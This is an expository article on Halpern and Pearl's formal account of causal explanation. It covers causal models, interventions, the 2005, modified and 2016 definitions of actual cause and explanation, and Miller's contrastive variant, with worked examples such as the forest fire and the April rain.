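# Halpern and Pearl's causal account of explanation

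## The account in outline and the causal models it rests on

The Halpern–Pearl account of explanation is a formal definition of what it takes for one fact to explain another to a particular person. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern of Cornell University and Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it between 2000 and 2005, and Halpern revised it in a 2016 book. They define an explanation as a fact that the hearer does not know for certain, but that would be a cause of the thing she wants explained (the *explanandum*) in every situation she considers possible in which the fact holds. *Causes and Explanations*, Part II (2005), borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If she knows that asbestos can cause lung cancer but not that Johansson worked with it for years, his old job explains the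 illness to her. A former workmate who remembers the job learns nothing from hearing about it, and may instead need to be told that asbestos can cause lung cancer.

Halpern and Pearl wanted a definition partly for engineering reasons. Programs that plan, diagnose or converse have to explain their findings if users are to trust them, and nobody can write a program that generates explanations without an exact idea of what counts as one. The best-known philosophical accounts did not help much, because they got some very simple cases backwards.

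### Why explanation needs causes

Carl Hempel held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws of nature and a statement of the particular conditions. If a flagpole is ten metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, we can derive by geometry that its shadow is ten metres long, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow. But we can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. On Hempel's account, the length of the shadow would then explain the height of the pole, which is absurd.

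Wesley Salmon proposed instead that explanations cite what is statistically relevant to the explanandum. But relevance, in its basic form, is symmetrical. If P(A | B) is greater than P(A), then P(B | A) is greater than P(B) by the same factor. Learning that a pole is tall raises the probability that its shadow is long, and learning that the shadow is long raises the probability that the pole is tall. Halpern and Pearl argue that both accounts fail because everyday explanation has a direction, which neither logical implication nor probabilistic dependence supplies.

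Causation does supply one, so it may seem odd that philosophers did not simply define explanation in terms of causes. David Lewis came close, holding in 1986 that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, though he offered no formal definition. Halpern and Pearl, following the philosopher James Woodward, attribute other philosophers' reluctance to a fear of circularity. If our understanding of what causes what depends on our sense of what explains what, then defining explanation in terms of causes is circular. Halpern and Pearl answer that their definition uses only formal features of a causal model (its variables, its equations and their solutions), none of which depends on the notion of explanation.

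The definition of causation faces the same worry about circularity, since a causal model already contains causal information. In Part I (2005), the companion paper on causes, Halpern and Pearl reply that they want to use general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to answer questions about particular events, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000. They are not trying to reduce causation to something noncausal. This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves us without an account of what causation is in other terms, and it makes every verdict depend on whoever wrote the model. Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence and even like it, because a dispute about causes then becomes a dispute about which model represents the world better, which they point out is what people argue about in court anyway.

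### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the values of the *exogenous* variables. The remaining variables are *endogenous*, and each has exactly one equation, which determines its value from the values of the other variables.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a forest fire to show how this goes. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Three endogenous variables are enough:

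- L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not;
- MD is 1 if the arsonist drops the match and 0 if he does not;
- FF is 1 if there is a forest fire and 0 if there is not.

There is one exogenous variable, U, whose value is a pair (i, j). The arsonist drops the match if i = 1, and lightning strikes if j = 1, so the equations for the two sources of fire are MD = i and L = j. The equation for the fire itself depends on whether one source is enough to start it. If so, the equation is FF = L ∨ MD. If both are needed, perhaps because the wood is damp, it is FF = L ∧ MD.

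A *context* is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables, so here there are four contexts. Halpern and Pearl mostly consider models without feedback, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on those before it. In such a model the context determines the values of all the other variables, which can be found by solving the equations in that order. In context (1, 1) we get MD = 1, L = 1 and FF = 1 in both stories. In context (1, 0), with a match and no lightning, the forest burns if either source suffices but not if both are needed. A causal model M together with a context u is called a *setting* (the 2005 papers call it a "situation"), and (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that setting.

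So far a model describes only what happens. Halpern and Pearl use *interventions* to describe what would have happened. The formula [X←x]φ means that φ would hold if something from outside set X to the value x. To find out whether it is true, we replace the equation for X with X = x, keep the other equations and the context unchanged, and solve again. Suppose that the match fell and the lightning struck. If either source suffices, [MD←0](FF = 1) is true, because the lightning burns the forest without the match. If both are needed, [MD←0](FF = 0) is true, because the lightning alone does not start a fire.

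These equations supply the direction that Hempel and Salmon could not. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. Intervening to prevent the fire does not change the weather, so [FF←0](L = 1) is true in context (1, 1). Learning that there was no fire is different, because in the either-suffices story anyone who learned that could conclude that there had been no lightning. The flagpole example has the same asymmetry. The equation for the shadow's length has the pole's height on its right-hand side (height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation), while the pole's height does not depend on the shadow. Lengthening the pole therefore lengthens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by holding up a board does not change the pole.

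The modeller chooses which variables to include and which to treat as endogenous, and these choices matter because only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. For example, a modeller who leaves out oxygen, or treats it as exogenous, has ruled it out as a cause of the fire. That is sensible for most forest fires. For a fire on Mount Everest, as Halpern and Pearl note, one might well want to treat oxygen as endogenous, and then its presence may count as a cause.

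### But-for causes, and why they are not enough

Equations of this kind express general knowledge, but an explanation needs the *actual cause*, the particular event that brought about this particular fire. The natural first attempt at a definition is the but-for test used in law. X = x is a *but-for cause* of φ if both in fact hold and φ would have been false had X taken some other value x′, written (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′]¬φ.

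When both sources of fire are needed, the but-for test gives the right answer. The forest would survive without the lightning or without the match, so each is a but-for cause. When either source is enough, neither passes the test, because the other would still have burned the forest. The test also fails in cases where hardly anyone doubts the answer. In a well-known philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Suzy's throw is surely the cause, but it fails the test because the bottle would have shattered without it.

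The repair has two steps, and the first is to write a better model. Suppose there are only three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. This has exactly the form of the either-suffices fire, and Suzy and Billy play interchangeable parts in it, so no definition could tell them apart. What makes us favour Suzy is that her rock hit the bottle. So Halpern and Pearl add two variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle), and use these equations:

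- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

The second step is to hold something fixed while running the but-for test. If we only set ST to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle breaks. But if we also hold BH at 0, its actual value, the bottle survives, so [ST←0, BH←0](BS = 0) is true. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause given that Billy's rock did not hit. The same method does not work for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold SH at 0, and its actual value was 1. With SH at 1, the bottle breaks whatever Billy does.

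Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, offer a reason for thinking that holding variables fixed is more than an ad hoc way to get the right answer about the bottle. It isolates a single route from cause to effect. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision by two routes, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To find out whether gender mattered through salary, one should vary gender while keeping perceived reliability at its actual value. In the case of the bottle, the route of interest runs through Suzy's rock.

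A more awkward complaint is that the variables SH and BH build the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl consider giving BS three values, for "unbroken", "broken by Suzy's rock" and "broken by Billy's rock", but say that this "borders on cheating". They then build a version in which no equation mentions whose rock broke the bottle. It divides the story into successive moments. A rock hits at moment i if someone throws at i and the bottle is not already broken: Hᵢ = Tᵢ ∧ ¬BSᵢ₋₁. The bottle is broken at moment i if it was broken before or a rock hits it now: BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ ∨ Hᵢ. If Suzy throws at the first moment and Billy at the second, Suzy's throw still comes out as a cause and Billy's does not. This answers most of the complaint, though the model must still contain some variable whose value depends on which rock broke the bottle. That requirement seems fair. A prosecutor who wants to show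 that one gunman and not another fired the fatal shot also has to produce evidence that distinguishes them, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

### Actual cause in 2005 and after

The definition that Halpern published in 2015, and which goes by the name of the *modified* definition, is a direct write-up of this idea. Here X may stand for several variables at once. X = x is an actual cause of φ in the setting (M, u) if three conditions hold:

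1. X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
2. There are some other endogenous variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2 by itself.

Condition 3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match did.

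The 2005 definition differs only in the middle condition, which lets the variables in W take values w′ other than their actual ones. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, one may suppose that Billy does not throw, so that whether the bottle shatters depends only on Suzy's throw. This change alone would make the definition far too permissive, since supposing that Suzy does not throw would make Billy's throw a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that, with X at its actual value, φ remains true when any subset of the variables in W take their new values and any subset of the remaining variables are held at their actual values. Billy's throw does not meet this requirement and so is not a cause, because if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is held at 0, its actual value, the bottle does not shatter.

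The 2005 and modified definitions agree on Suzy and Billy, and they agree wherever a single event is a but-for cause. They disagree about the forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start. Under the 2005 definition, the lightning is a cause by itself, because the fire would depend on it if nobody had dropped a match. By the same argument, the match is also a cause. The modified definition does not allow this supposition, because someone did drop a match. With MD held at 1, the forest burns even without the lightning. Preventing the fire requires changing both L and MD, so the one actual cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1, and the lightning and the match are each only *part of a cause*.

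Most people asked about the fire would probably name the lightning, or the match, as a cause, which favours the 2005 definition. Halpern grants that this verdict has some merit. In favour of the modified definition, he points out that it distinguishes the forest fire in which either the lightning or the match would have been enough from the one in which both were needed. Under the 2005 definition, each is a cause in both fires. He also suggests that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense, and he proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the 2005 one. So on this example the disagreement is shallower than it looks and comes close to being about how to use the word "cause", though it still matters a good deal for explanation.

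Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any of these definitions is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### The versions and their dates

The definition of explanation has changed along with the definition of cause, and much confusion comes from mixing the versions. Halpern and Pearl first presented both definitions in a single preprint, *Causes and Explanations*, in November 2000. Separate conference papers on causes and explanations followed in 2001. The definition of cause in Halpern and Pearl (2001) was inspired by Pearl's earlier "causal beam", which they considered less transparent than their new definition and worse at handling some of the hard cases. The journal versions, Parts I and II, came out in 2005.

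Halpern and Pearl made their definition of cause stricter between 2001 and 2005 because of an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads a gun and shoots it. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the prisoner's life would depend on A if B shot and C did not. The 2005 definition also requires that the death still follow from A's loading the gun when only some of these changes are made. If C does not shoot and B still does not, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is not a cause.

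Further counterexamples led Halpern to the modified definition of 2015. In one of them, an assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have died without it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are, and some readers may still object to that.

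The 2016 version of the definition of explanation appears in Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) and builds on the modified definition of cause. Halpern and Pass restated the definition of explanation in November 2025 and extended it to frameworks other than causal models. Halpern, a professor at Cornell since 1996 (The Cornell Daily Sun, *A Renaissance Man*, 2026), died on 13 February 2026 at the age of 72 (Bangs Funeral Home, *Joseph Halpern*, 2026).

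The terminology changes between versions of the account. The 2000 preprint uses "weak cause" and the 2005 paper uses "sufficient cause" for a cause that may include irrelevant conjuncts, such as the match together with the sneeze. In the 2016 version, a sufficient cause must also guarantee the effect in every context. The labels EX1 to EX4, which mark the clauses of the definition of explanation, also stand for different clauses in 2005 and 2016.

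Halpern and Pearl remark that their definition of explanation is to some extent modular, in that another definition of cause could replace theirs if it is stated in the same framework. Hitchcock (2021) lists more than a dozen attempts to refine the definition of cause within the same formalism. But replacing the definition of cause can change what counts as an explanation. For example, suppose that in the either-suffices fire the hearer thinks there may have been lightning, a match, or both. Under the 2005 definitions, "lightning struck" explains the fire to her, since lightning is a cause in every context she considers possible in which it struck. If the modified definition of cause is used with the 2005 definition of explanation, lightning is only part of a cause in the context where both events occurred, so it no longer explains the fire, and neither does the match. The only explanation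 left is that both occurred, which is more than she should need to hear about a fire that either could have started. Halpern avoided this in 2016 by also rewriting the clauses of the definition of explanation, so that it is enough for some conjunct of the candidate to be part of a cause.

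## Stating the question: the model, the hearer's knowledge and the contrast

Consider again a hearer who sees a burnt forest and thinks that lightning struck, that someone dropped a match, or both. Halpern and Pearl describe her only by those three possibilities. To state a why-question, we need a causal model, a list of the contexts the hearer considers possible, and the explanandum. We need them before testing any answer, because the same answer can satisfy one hearer and be useless to another.

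### What the hearer considers possible

Halpern and Pearl call the list of contexts the hearer's *epistemic state* and write it K. She knows a fact if it is true in every context in K, and she considers it possible if it is true in at least one. Someone who knows that lightning struck but is unsure about the match has two contexts in K, both with lightning and only one with a match. If she learns that there was a match, we delete the other context. (All this assumes that she knows the causal model. For a hearer who is unsure of the causal laws, K has to contain settings, so that the model can vary too.)

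In the 2005 definition, the explanandum must be true in every context in K, because the hearer takes it as an established fact. K therefore depends on which causes the modeller has included. Suppose that two arsonists can burn down a forest only if both drop matches. If the model contains no other source of fire, anyone who knows that the forest burned can work out that both arsonists did it, so K has one context and there is nothing left to explain. If the model also includes lightning and unattended campfires, the hearer may be unsure whether either arsonist was involved, and "both arsonists dropped matches" can be an explanation. Naming only one of them would not be enough, since the hearer would want to know who the accomplice was.

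The 2016 definition drops this requirement, so K may also contain contexts in which the explanandum is false. Halpern (2024) gives three examples in *Mathematical Explanations*. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, and K contains all four combinations of the two, including the one with neither, each explains the fire by itself. If both are needed and K is the same, only the two together explain it. If both are needed and the hearer knows that lightning struck, the match explains the fire by itself.

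The two versions give different results for that last hearer. She considers two contexts possible, and in one of them, with lightning and no match, there was no fire. Under the 2005 definition we would have to delete that context, which leaves only one, so she gets no explanation. Under the 2016 definition she gets one, although Halpern calls it trivial because she could have inferred the match from the fire. Only the 2016 definition requires a candidate to be enough to produce the explanandum, and the contexts without a fire are used to test this.

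This difference is easy to overlook when comparing the versions. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, take the fire that either source could have started, put all four contexts in K, and find that the 2005 definition yields no explanations, which they count against it. But there is no fire in one of the four contexts, so no answer could have satisfied the definition. Someone asking the question in the 2005 form would have removed that context first. Lightning would then explain the fire under the 2005 definition of actual cause, though not under the modified one, which McAreavey and Liu use throughout.

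K can also leave out possibilities that the hearer has not strictly ruled out, perhaps because they are too unlikely to bother with. Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the 2016 definition lets hearers restrict the options they consider.

Defining knowledge as truth in every context has the awkward consequence that everybody knows all of mathematics. For example, 4373 is the sum of two squares because it is prime and one more than a multiple of four, and by Fermat's two-squares theorem every such prime is the sum of two squares. But this explanation is true in every causal model, so the hearer counts as already knowing it and it cannot explain anything to her. Halpern proposes letting K include "impossible" models in which 4373 is not prime. Outside mathematics, we still have to assume that the hearer has drawn every conclusion that follows from what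 she knows.

### The April rain

An example Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows how much depends on K and on the exact explanandum. Heavy rain fell in April, there were electrical storms in May and June, and in June the lightning set the forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and not in June, so the but-for test seems to make the rain a cause of the fire. Yet it sounds wrong to say that rain caused a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl answer that the rain caused the fire to happen in June and not in May, but did not cause there to be a fire.

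Their model has three endogenous variables:

- AS ("April showers") is 1 if it rained heavily in April and 0 if it did not;
- ES ("electric storms") is (1,0) for a storm in May only, (0,1) for June only, (1,1) for both months and (0,0) for neither;
- F is 0 if the forest does not burn, 1 if it burns in May and 2 if it burns in June.

Halpern and Pearl do not give the equation for F, but they say that any storm leads to a fire in one month or the other, whether or not it rained. Whether there was a fire (F = 1 ∨ F = 2) therefore never depends on the rain, but whether there was a fire in June (F = 2) does when there are storms in both months.

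Three hearers differ in what they know. Ann knows that there was a fire and at least one storm, but not when they happened, and she knows nothing about the rain. She asks why there was a fire. Ben knows that the fire was in June, and asks why there was a fire in June. Carol knows everything that happened. The table lists the contexts and who considers each one possible.

| Heavy rain in April | Storms | Fire | Considered possible by |
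|---|---|---|---|
| no | May only | May | Ann |
| no | June only | June | Ann, Ben |
| no | May and June | May | Ann |
| yes | May only | May | Ann |
| yes | June only | June | Ann, Ben |
| yes | May and June | June | Ann, Ben, Carol |

Under the 2005 definition, an answer must be a sufficient cause of the explanandum (here, a cause that may include unnecessary conjuncts) in every context in K where the answer is true. No smaller part of the answer may meet that condition. The answer must also be true in some contexts in K and false in others, so that the hearer considers it possible but does not already know it.

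Ann has three explanations: "there was a storm in May only", "there was a storm in June only" and "there were storms in both months". In every context where one of these is true, there would have been no fire without the storms. Neither the rain nor its absence explains the fire to her, because neither is a cause of there being a fire in any of her six contexts.

For Ben, "there was a storm in June only" and "there were storms in both months" both explain the June fire, and so does "it rained heavily in April". We need to check the rain in two contexts. If there were storms in both months, the rain is a but-for cause, because without it the fire would have come in May. If the only storm was in June, the forest would have burned in June anyway, and the rain counts as a cause only because the 2005 definition lets us suppose there was also a storm in May. This is hard to accept, since the rain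 cannot have delayed a fire that nothing would have started. The modified definition of cause does not allow this supposition, so the rain is not even part of a cause in that context and does not explain the June fire to Ben.

For Carol, nothing counts as an explanation of the fire or of its date, because she already knows why the forest burned when it did. In the formal definition, an explanation must be true in one context in K and false in another, and her K has only one context.

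The table omits the person most likely to ask about the date. She knows that there were storms in both months and wonders why the forest did not burn in May, so "because it rained heavily in April" is exactly the answer she needs. But only one context with storms in both months has a fire in June, so under the 2005 definition she already knows about the rain, and it does not count as an explanation for her. Under the 2016 definition the rain does explain the June fire to her, but only trivially. Both results depend on her having inferred the rain from the date of the fire, which real people often fail to do.

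### June rather than May

Ben's question, *Why was there a fire in June?*, is ambiguous because he could be contrasting a fire in June with a fire in May or with no fire at all. The rain explains why the fire happened in June rather than May, and the June storm explains why there was a fire at all.

Many philosophers hold that all why-questions are contrastive. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) says they are typically asked relative to a set of relevant alternatives, which often depends on the conversation. In *Contrastive explanation* (2021), the computer scientist Tim Miller builds the alternative into the Halpern–Pearl definition. He treats the question as "why P rather than Q?", where P is the *fact* and Q is the *foil*, an alternative that did not happen and could not have happened together with P. If a program labels a picture as a crow, the bird's beak, feathers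 and wings may be a good explanation of the label, but they don't explain well why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too.

Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, holds that "why P rather than Q?" is a different question from "why P and not Q?", which the original definition could handle. Suppose that a program labels a picture "bee" based on the insect's legs, wings, eyes and stinger, and that we know only that the insect has four wings. We cannot give the full cause of the label, but we can explain why it was "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly has two wings.

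An answer to a contrastive question is a pair, written ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. It is a *contrastive cause* of the fact rather than the foil if

1. X = x is a cause of the fact, or part of one;
2. the foil is false;
3. there is some intervention under which X = y would be a cause of the foil, or part of one;
4. each variable in X has different values in the two halves of the pair;
5. no larger set of variables containing X meets the other conditions.

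For the bee and the fly, this gives ⟨four wings, two wings⟩ and ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩. Both insects have six legs, so the fourth condition excludes legs, even though the number of legs is a cause of the label "bee". In the context with April rain and storms in both months, ⟨heavy rain, no heavy rain⟩ is a contrastive cause of a June fire rather than a May fire. The rain is a cause of the June fire, and its absence would have been a cause of a May fire.

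A contrastive *explanation* takes account of what the hearer knows, as the 2005 definition does. She must know that the fact is true and the foil false. The pair must be a contrastive cause (again possibly with idle conjuncts) in every context in K in which its first half is true, it must contain nothing superfluous, and she must be unsure of both halves. Suppose that the program is given a picture of a spider that has lost a leg and returns "unknown". For a hearer who knows only that the spider has eight eyes and no stinger, the 2005 explanation is that it has seven legs. The contrastive explanation of "unknown" rather than "spider" is that it has seven legs and would need eight. Miller also defines a version for two things that both happened, such as one picture getting the label "bee" and another the label "fly". That version needs two epistemic states, one for each picture.

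Contrastive explanations are shorter and address what puzzled the hearer, but they inherit any flaws in the ordinary definition of explanation they build on. McAreavey and Liu consider a forest that burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has been spilled. The hearer knows that lightning struck, and that if there was a match there was also benzine. Under Miller's definition, one explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match, rather than somebody dropping one. This is nonsense, and McAreavey and Liu trace it to the 2005 definition of explanation. They show that, as long as the fact and the foil exclude each other, Miller's definition amounts to comparing parts of an ordinary explanation of the fact with parts of an ordinary explanation of the foil, so a different ordinary definition can be substituted. The absurd answer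 disappears when they use either Halpern's 2016 definition or a later one by J. Borner.

### Choosing the variables

All of this takes the causal model as given, but the modeller's choice of variables can determine whether there is an explanation. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. The owner knows of only one possible cause, a faulty picture tube. She also knows that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons when the tube is working.

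The model has two endogenous variables, T (1 if the tube works) and P (1 if there is a picture), and two exogenous ones. U₀ determines whether the tube works, so T = U₀. U₁ stands for the unnamed causes. If U₁ = 1, the picture follows the tube and P = T. If U₁ = 0, there is no picture whatever the tube does. Since the owner knows that there is no picture, she considers three contexts possible:

- the tube is faulty and nothing else is wrong (U₀ = 0, U₁ = 1);
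- the tube works but the unnamed cause is present (U₀ = 1, U₁ = 0);
- the tube is faulty and the unnamed cause is present too (U₀ = 0, U₁ = 0).

In the context where both things have gone wrong, the faulty tube is not a cause of the missing picture, because a working tube would not have brought the picture back. K therefore contains a context in which "the tube is faulty" is true but not a cause, so it is not an explanation, although it may still be a good partial one. Only endogenous variables can appear in explanations, so the unnamed cause cannot be an explanation either, and the missing picture is inexplicable.

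We can name the unnamed cause by adding an endogenous variable I with the equation I = U₁ and setting P = T ∧ I. Then I = 0 is a cause of the missing picture in both contexts where it holds, and it explains the missing picture. The faulty tube also becomes a full explanation, because when both faults are present, the picture now depends on the tube if we suppose that I = 1. We gain these explanations without learning anything about televisions. Halpern and Pearl remark that people quite commonly add variables in this way, for example when they introduce gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events, or when doctors name a cluster of symptoms and the name can then serve as an explanation.

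This makes explanations look too easy to produce. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may explain a car crash by the design of the road and a psychologist by the driver's recent breakup, and both answers can be reasonable. But once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are right, since the equations predict what interventions would do. A bad choice of variables tends to produce equations that predict wrongly or cannot express something relevant. One could hold the name of a syndrome to the same standard by asking whether anyone can say what would happen to the symptoms if we removed the syndrome.

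Halpern and Hitchcock offer several more specific guidelines for choosing variables. Variables need enough values to express the relevant differences. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant, for example, the model must let the two officers give conflicting orders, not just give an order or stay silent. Different variables should not be logically related, so "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not both be variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. If adding more variables stops changing the verdict, that is a good sign that the model has enough. Adding a variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire would not change the verdict, but the rock-throwing model needed a variable for whose rock hit.

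They also recommend separate variables for events at different times, and criticise Halpern and Pearl's model of the April rain on this point. They simplify the example so that a careless camper will go camping in early June and start a forest fire unless there is a fire in May. If a single variable has the values "no fire", "May" and "June", the equations imply that starting a fire in June would cause him to go camping at the beginning of the month, which reverses cause and effect. Using one variable for a fire in May and another for a fire in June avoids the problem.

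In the April rain model nothing depends on F, so this does not happen. But one row of the table is odd, because the forest burns in May even though it rains heavily in April and the only storm is in May. If heavy rain protects the forest from May lightning when a June storm is coming, it should also protect it when none is. With separate variables for May and June, the natural equations are that the forest burns in May if there is a storm in May and no heavy rain in April, and burns in June if there is a storm in June and no fire in May. The odd row then has no fire, Ann is left with five contexts, and the verdicts for her stay the same.

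If we correct that row but keep the single variable F, "It did not rain heavily in April" becomes an explanation of the fire for Ann. It now counts as a cause even where the only storm was in June and the dry April made no difference. This is because the 2005 definition lets us suppose that the storm came in May instead, and then the forest burns if April was dry and survives if it was wet. The argument fails if we use separate variables, because the forest would then have to burn even when we hold "no fire in May" at its actual value, and it does not burn then if the only storm is in May.

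### Whether the explanation has to be true

The definition does not require an explanation to be true, because K describes only what the hearer considers possible and the actual world does not appear in the definition. Ann's three explanations exclude one another, so at most one is true, and the definition does not determine which. One might call each a *potential explanation*, meaning that it would explain the fire if it were true.

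We usually also expect an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl show how to add this requirement by defining explanation relative to a pair (K, u), where u is the actual context, and requiring that (M, u) ⊨ X = x. If it in fact rained and there were storms in both months, Ann is left with "there were storms in both months", and Ben loses "there was a storm in June only". One can also require that u be in K. Without this second requirement, K represents what the hearer believes, which may be wrong. If Ann were convinced that there had been only one storm, she would have two potential explanations, a storm in May only and a storm in June only, and both would be false. Halpern and Pearl leave both requirements optional.

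## Testing whether the candidate would be a sufficient cause

With a causal model, an explanandum φ and a set K of contexts that the hearer considers possible, we can test any answer someone offers her. A candidate answer is a conjunction of events, written X = x, where X stands for one or more endogenous variables. "Lightning struck" is a candidate, and so is "lightning struck and someone dropped a match". The 2005 and 2016 definitions test candidates differently. They agree on most simple cases, though often for different reasons, and disagree on some slightly more complex ones.

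### The 2005 conditions

According to Halpern and Pearl, X = x explains φ relative to K if

1. φ is true in every context in K;
2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true (the *cause* condition);
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the cause condition (*minimality*);
4. X = x is false in some context in K, so that the hearer does not already know it (*novelty*), and true in another, so that she has not ruled it out (*possibility*).

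"Sufficient cause" has its 2005 sense here, so it may contain idle conjuncts, like the arsonist's sneeze.

The definition lets idle conjuncts in and then removes them with a minimality condition, because an actual cause has no idle conjuncts in one particular context, while an explanation has to work in many. Take again the two arsonists who must both drop matches, in a model where lightning can also burn down the forest. The hearer considers three contexts possible. In the first, lightning started the fire and only the first arsonist dropped a match. In the second, lightning started the fire and only the second arsonist dropped a match. In the third, both dropped matches and there was no lightning. "The first arsonist dropped a match" fails the cause condition, because it is true in a context where his match had nothing to do with the fire. The same goes for the second arsonist. "Both dropped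 matches" is true only in the third context, where it is a sufficient cause, so it explains the fire. But it is not an actual cause there, since each match is a but-for cause by itself and the conjunction is therefore not minimal. If the definition required an actual cause, this hearer could not learn about both arsonists from one explanation.

The 2005 definition thus rules out the lone arsonist only because the hearer considers it possible that he dropped his match without causing the fire. None of its conditions directly requires an explanation to be sufficient for the explanandum.

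### The 2016 conditions

The 2016 definition does say so. X = x explains φ relative to K if

1. in every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ (*cause*);
2. [X←x]φ is true in every context in K, including those where X = x or φ is in fact false (*sufficiency*);
3. no smaller part of X = x meets both the cause condition and the sufficiency condition (*minimality*);
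4. X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K (*possibility*).

If, in addition, K contains a context where φ is true and X = x is false, the explanation is non-trivial. Otherwise it is still an explanation, but a trivial one, because the hearer could have inferred X = x from φ. The labels changed as follows.

| Condition | 2005 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer knows the explanandum | EX1 | dropped |
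| Cause | EX2 | EX1(a) |
| Sufficiency | none | EX1(b) |
| Minimality | EX3 | EX2 |
| Possibility | EX4, second half | EX3 |
| Novelty | EX4, first half | EX4, only for non-trivial explanations |

Halpern calls sufficiency the key part of the definition. *Causal Explanations* (Borner 2023), a dissertation that sets out to amend the Halpern–Pearl account, illustrates why one might want it. A detective knows that a forest burns only if there is both a lightning strike and a dropped match, and she wants to know why this one burned. Telling her that lightning struck gives her an actual cause, since the fire would not have happened without it. This does not satisfy her, because she knows that lightning alone would not have been enough.

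The sufficiency condition uses an intervention. We make lightning strike in every context in K, including those where it otherwise would not, let the context and the equations determine everything else, and check whether the forest burns.

### The forest fire, context by context

The forest fire example illustrates the conditions most simply when the hearer has ruled nothing out, not even that there was no fire. She considers four contexts possible. For both versions of the story, the table shows what happens in each context and what would happen there if we made lightning strike.

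| Context | Either suffices: fire? | Either suffices, lightning made to strike | Both needed: fire? | Both needed, lightning made to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither source | no | fire | no | no fire |
| lightning only | yes | fire | no | no fire |
| match only | yes | fire | no | fire |
| both | yes | fire | yes | fire |

Suppose first that either source is enough, and take "lightning struck" as the candidate.

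- *Sufficiency.* If we make lightning strike, the forest burns in all four contexts.
- *Cause.* Lightning and fire occur together in two contexts. With lightning only, the lightning is a but-for cause. With both sources, the actual cause (under the modified definition, which the 2016 version uses) is the lightning and the match together, and the lightning is part of it.
- *Minimality.* The candidate has only one conjunct, so there is nothing to remove.
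- *Possibility.* Lightning and fire occur together in at least one context.

So the lightning explains the fire, and non-trivially, because the hearer considers it possible that there was a fire without lightning. The match explains the fire for the same reason. "Lightning struck and someone dropped a match" meets the cause and sufficiency conditions, but it is not minimal, since either half alone meets them.

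Now suppose that the fire needs both sources. "Lightning struck" meets the cause condition, because lightning and a fire occur together only in the context with both sources, where the lightning is a but-for cause. It fails the sufficiency condition in the first two rows, where there is no match. The match fails in the same way. The two together guarantee a fire in every context, and neither does alone, so "lightning struck and someone dropped a match" is the explanation. Halpern does not mention that this explanation is trivial for this hearer. Only one of her contexts contains a fire, so she can infer both sources once she hears that the forest burned.

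Finally, suppose that the fire needs both sources and the hearer already knows that lightning struck. K then has only the second and fourth contexts. If we make someone drop a match, the forest burns in both contexts, so the match is sufficient given what she knows. It is also a but-for cause in the one context with a fire. The match alone therefore explains the fire, again trivially. Lightning alone does not, because K contains a context with lightning and no fire. The conjunction fails minimality because the match is enough without the lightning.

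### Causes and explanations change places

Halpern points out that these verdicts are the reverse of the verdicts about causes. The reversal appears when we compare the actual causes in the context with both lightning and a match to the explanations for the hearer who considers all four contexts possible.

| | Actual causes of the fire | Explanations of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Either source suffices | the lightning and the match together | the lightning; the match |
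| Both sources needed | the lightning; the match | the lightning and the match together |

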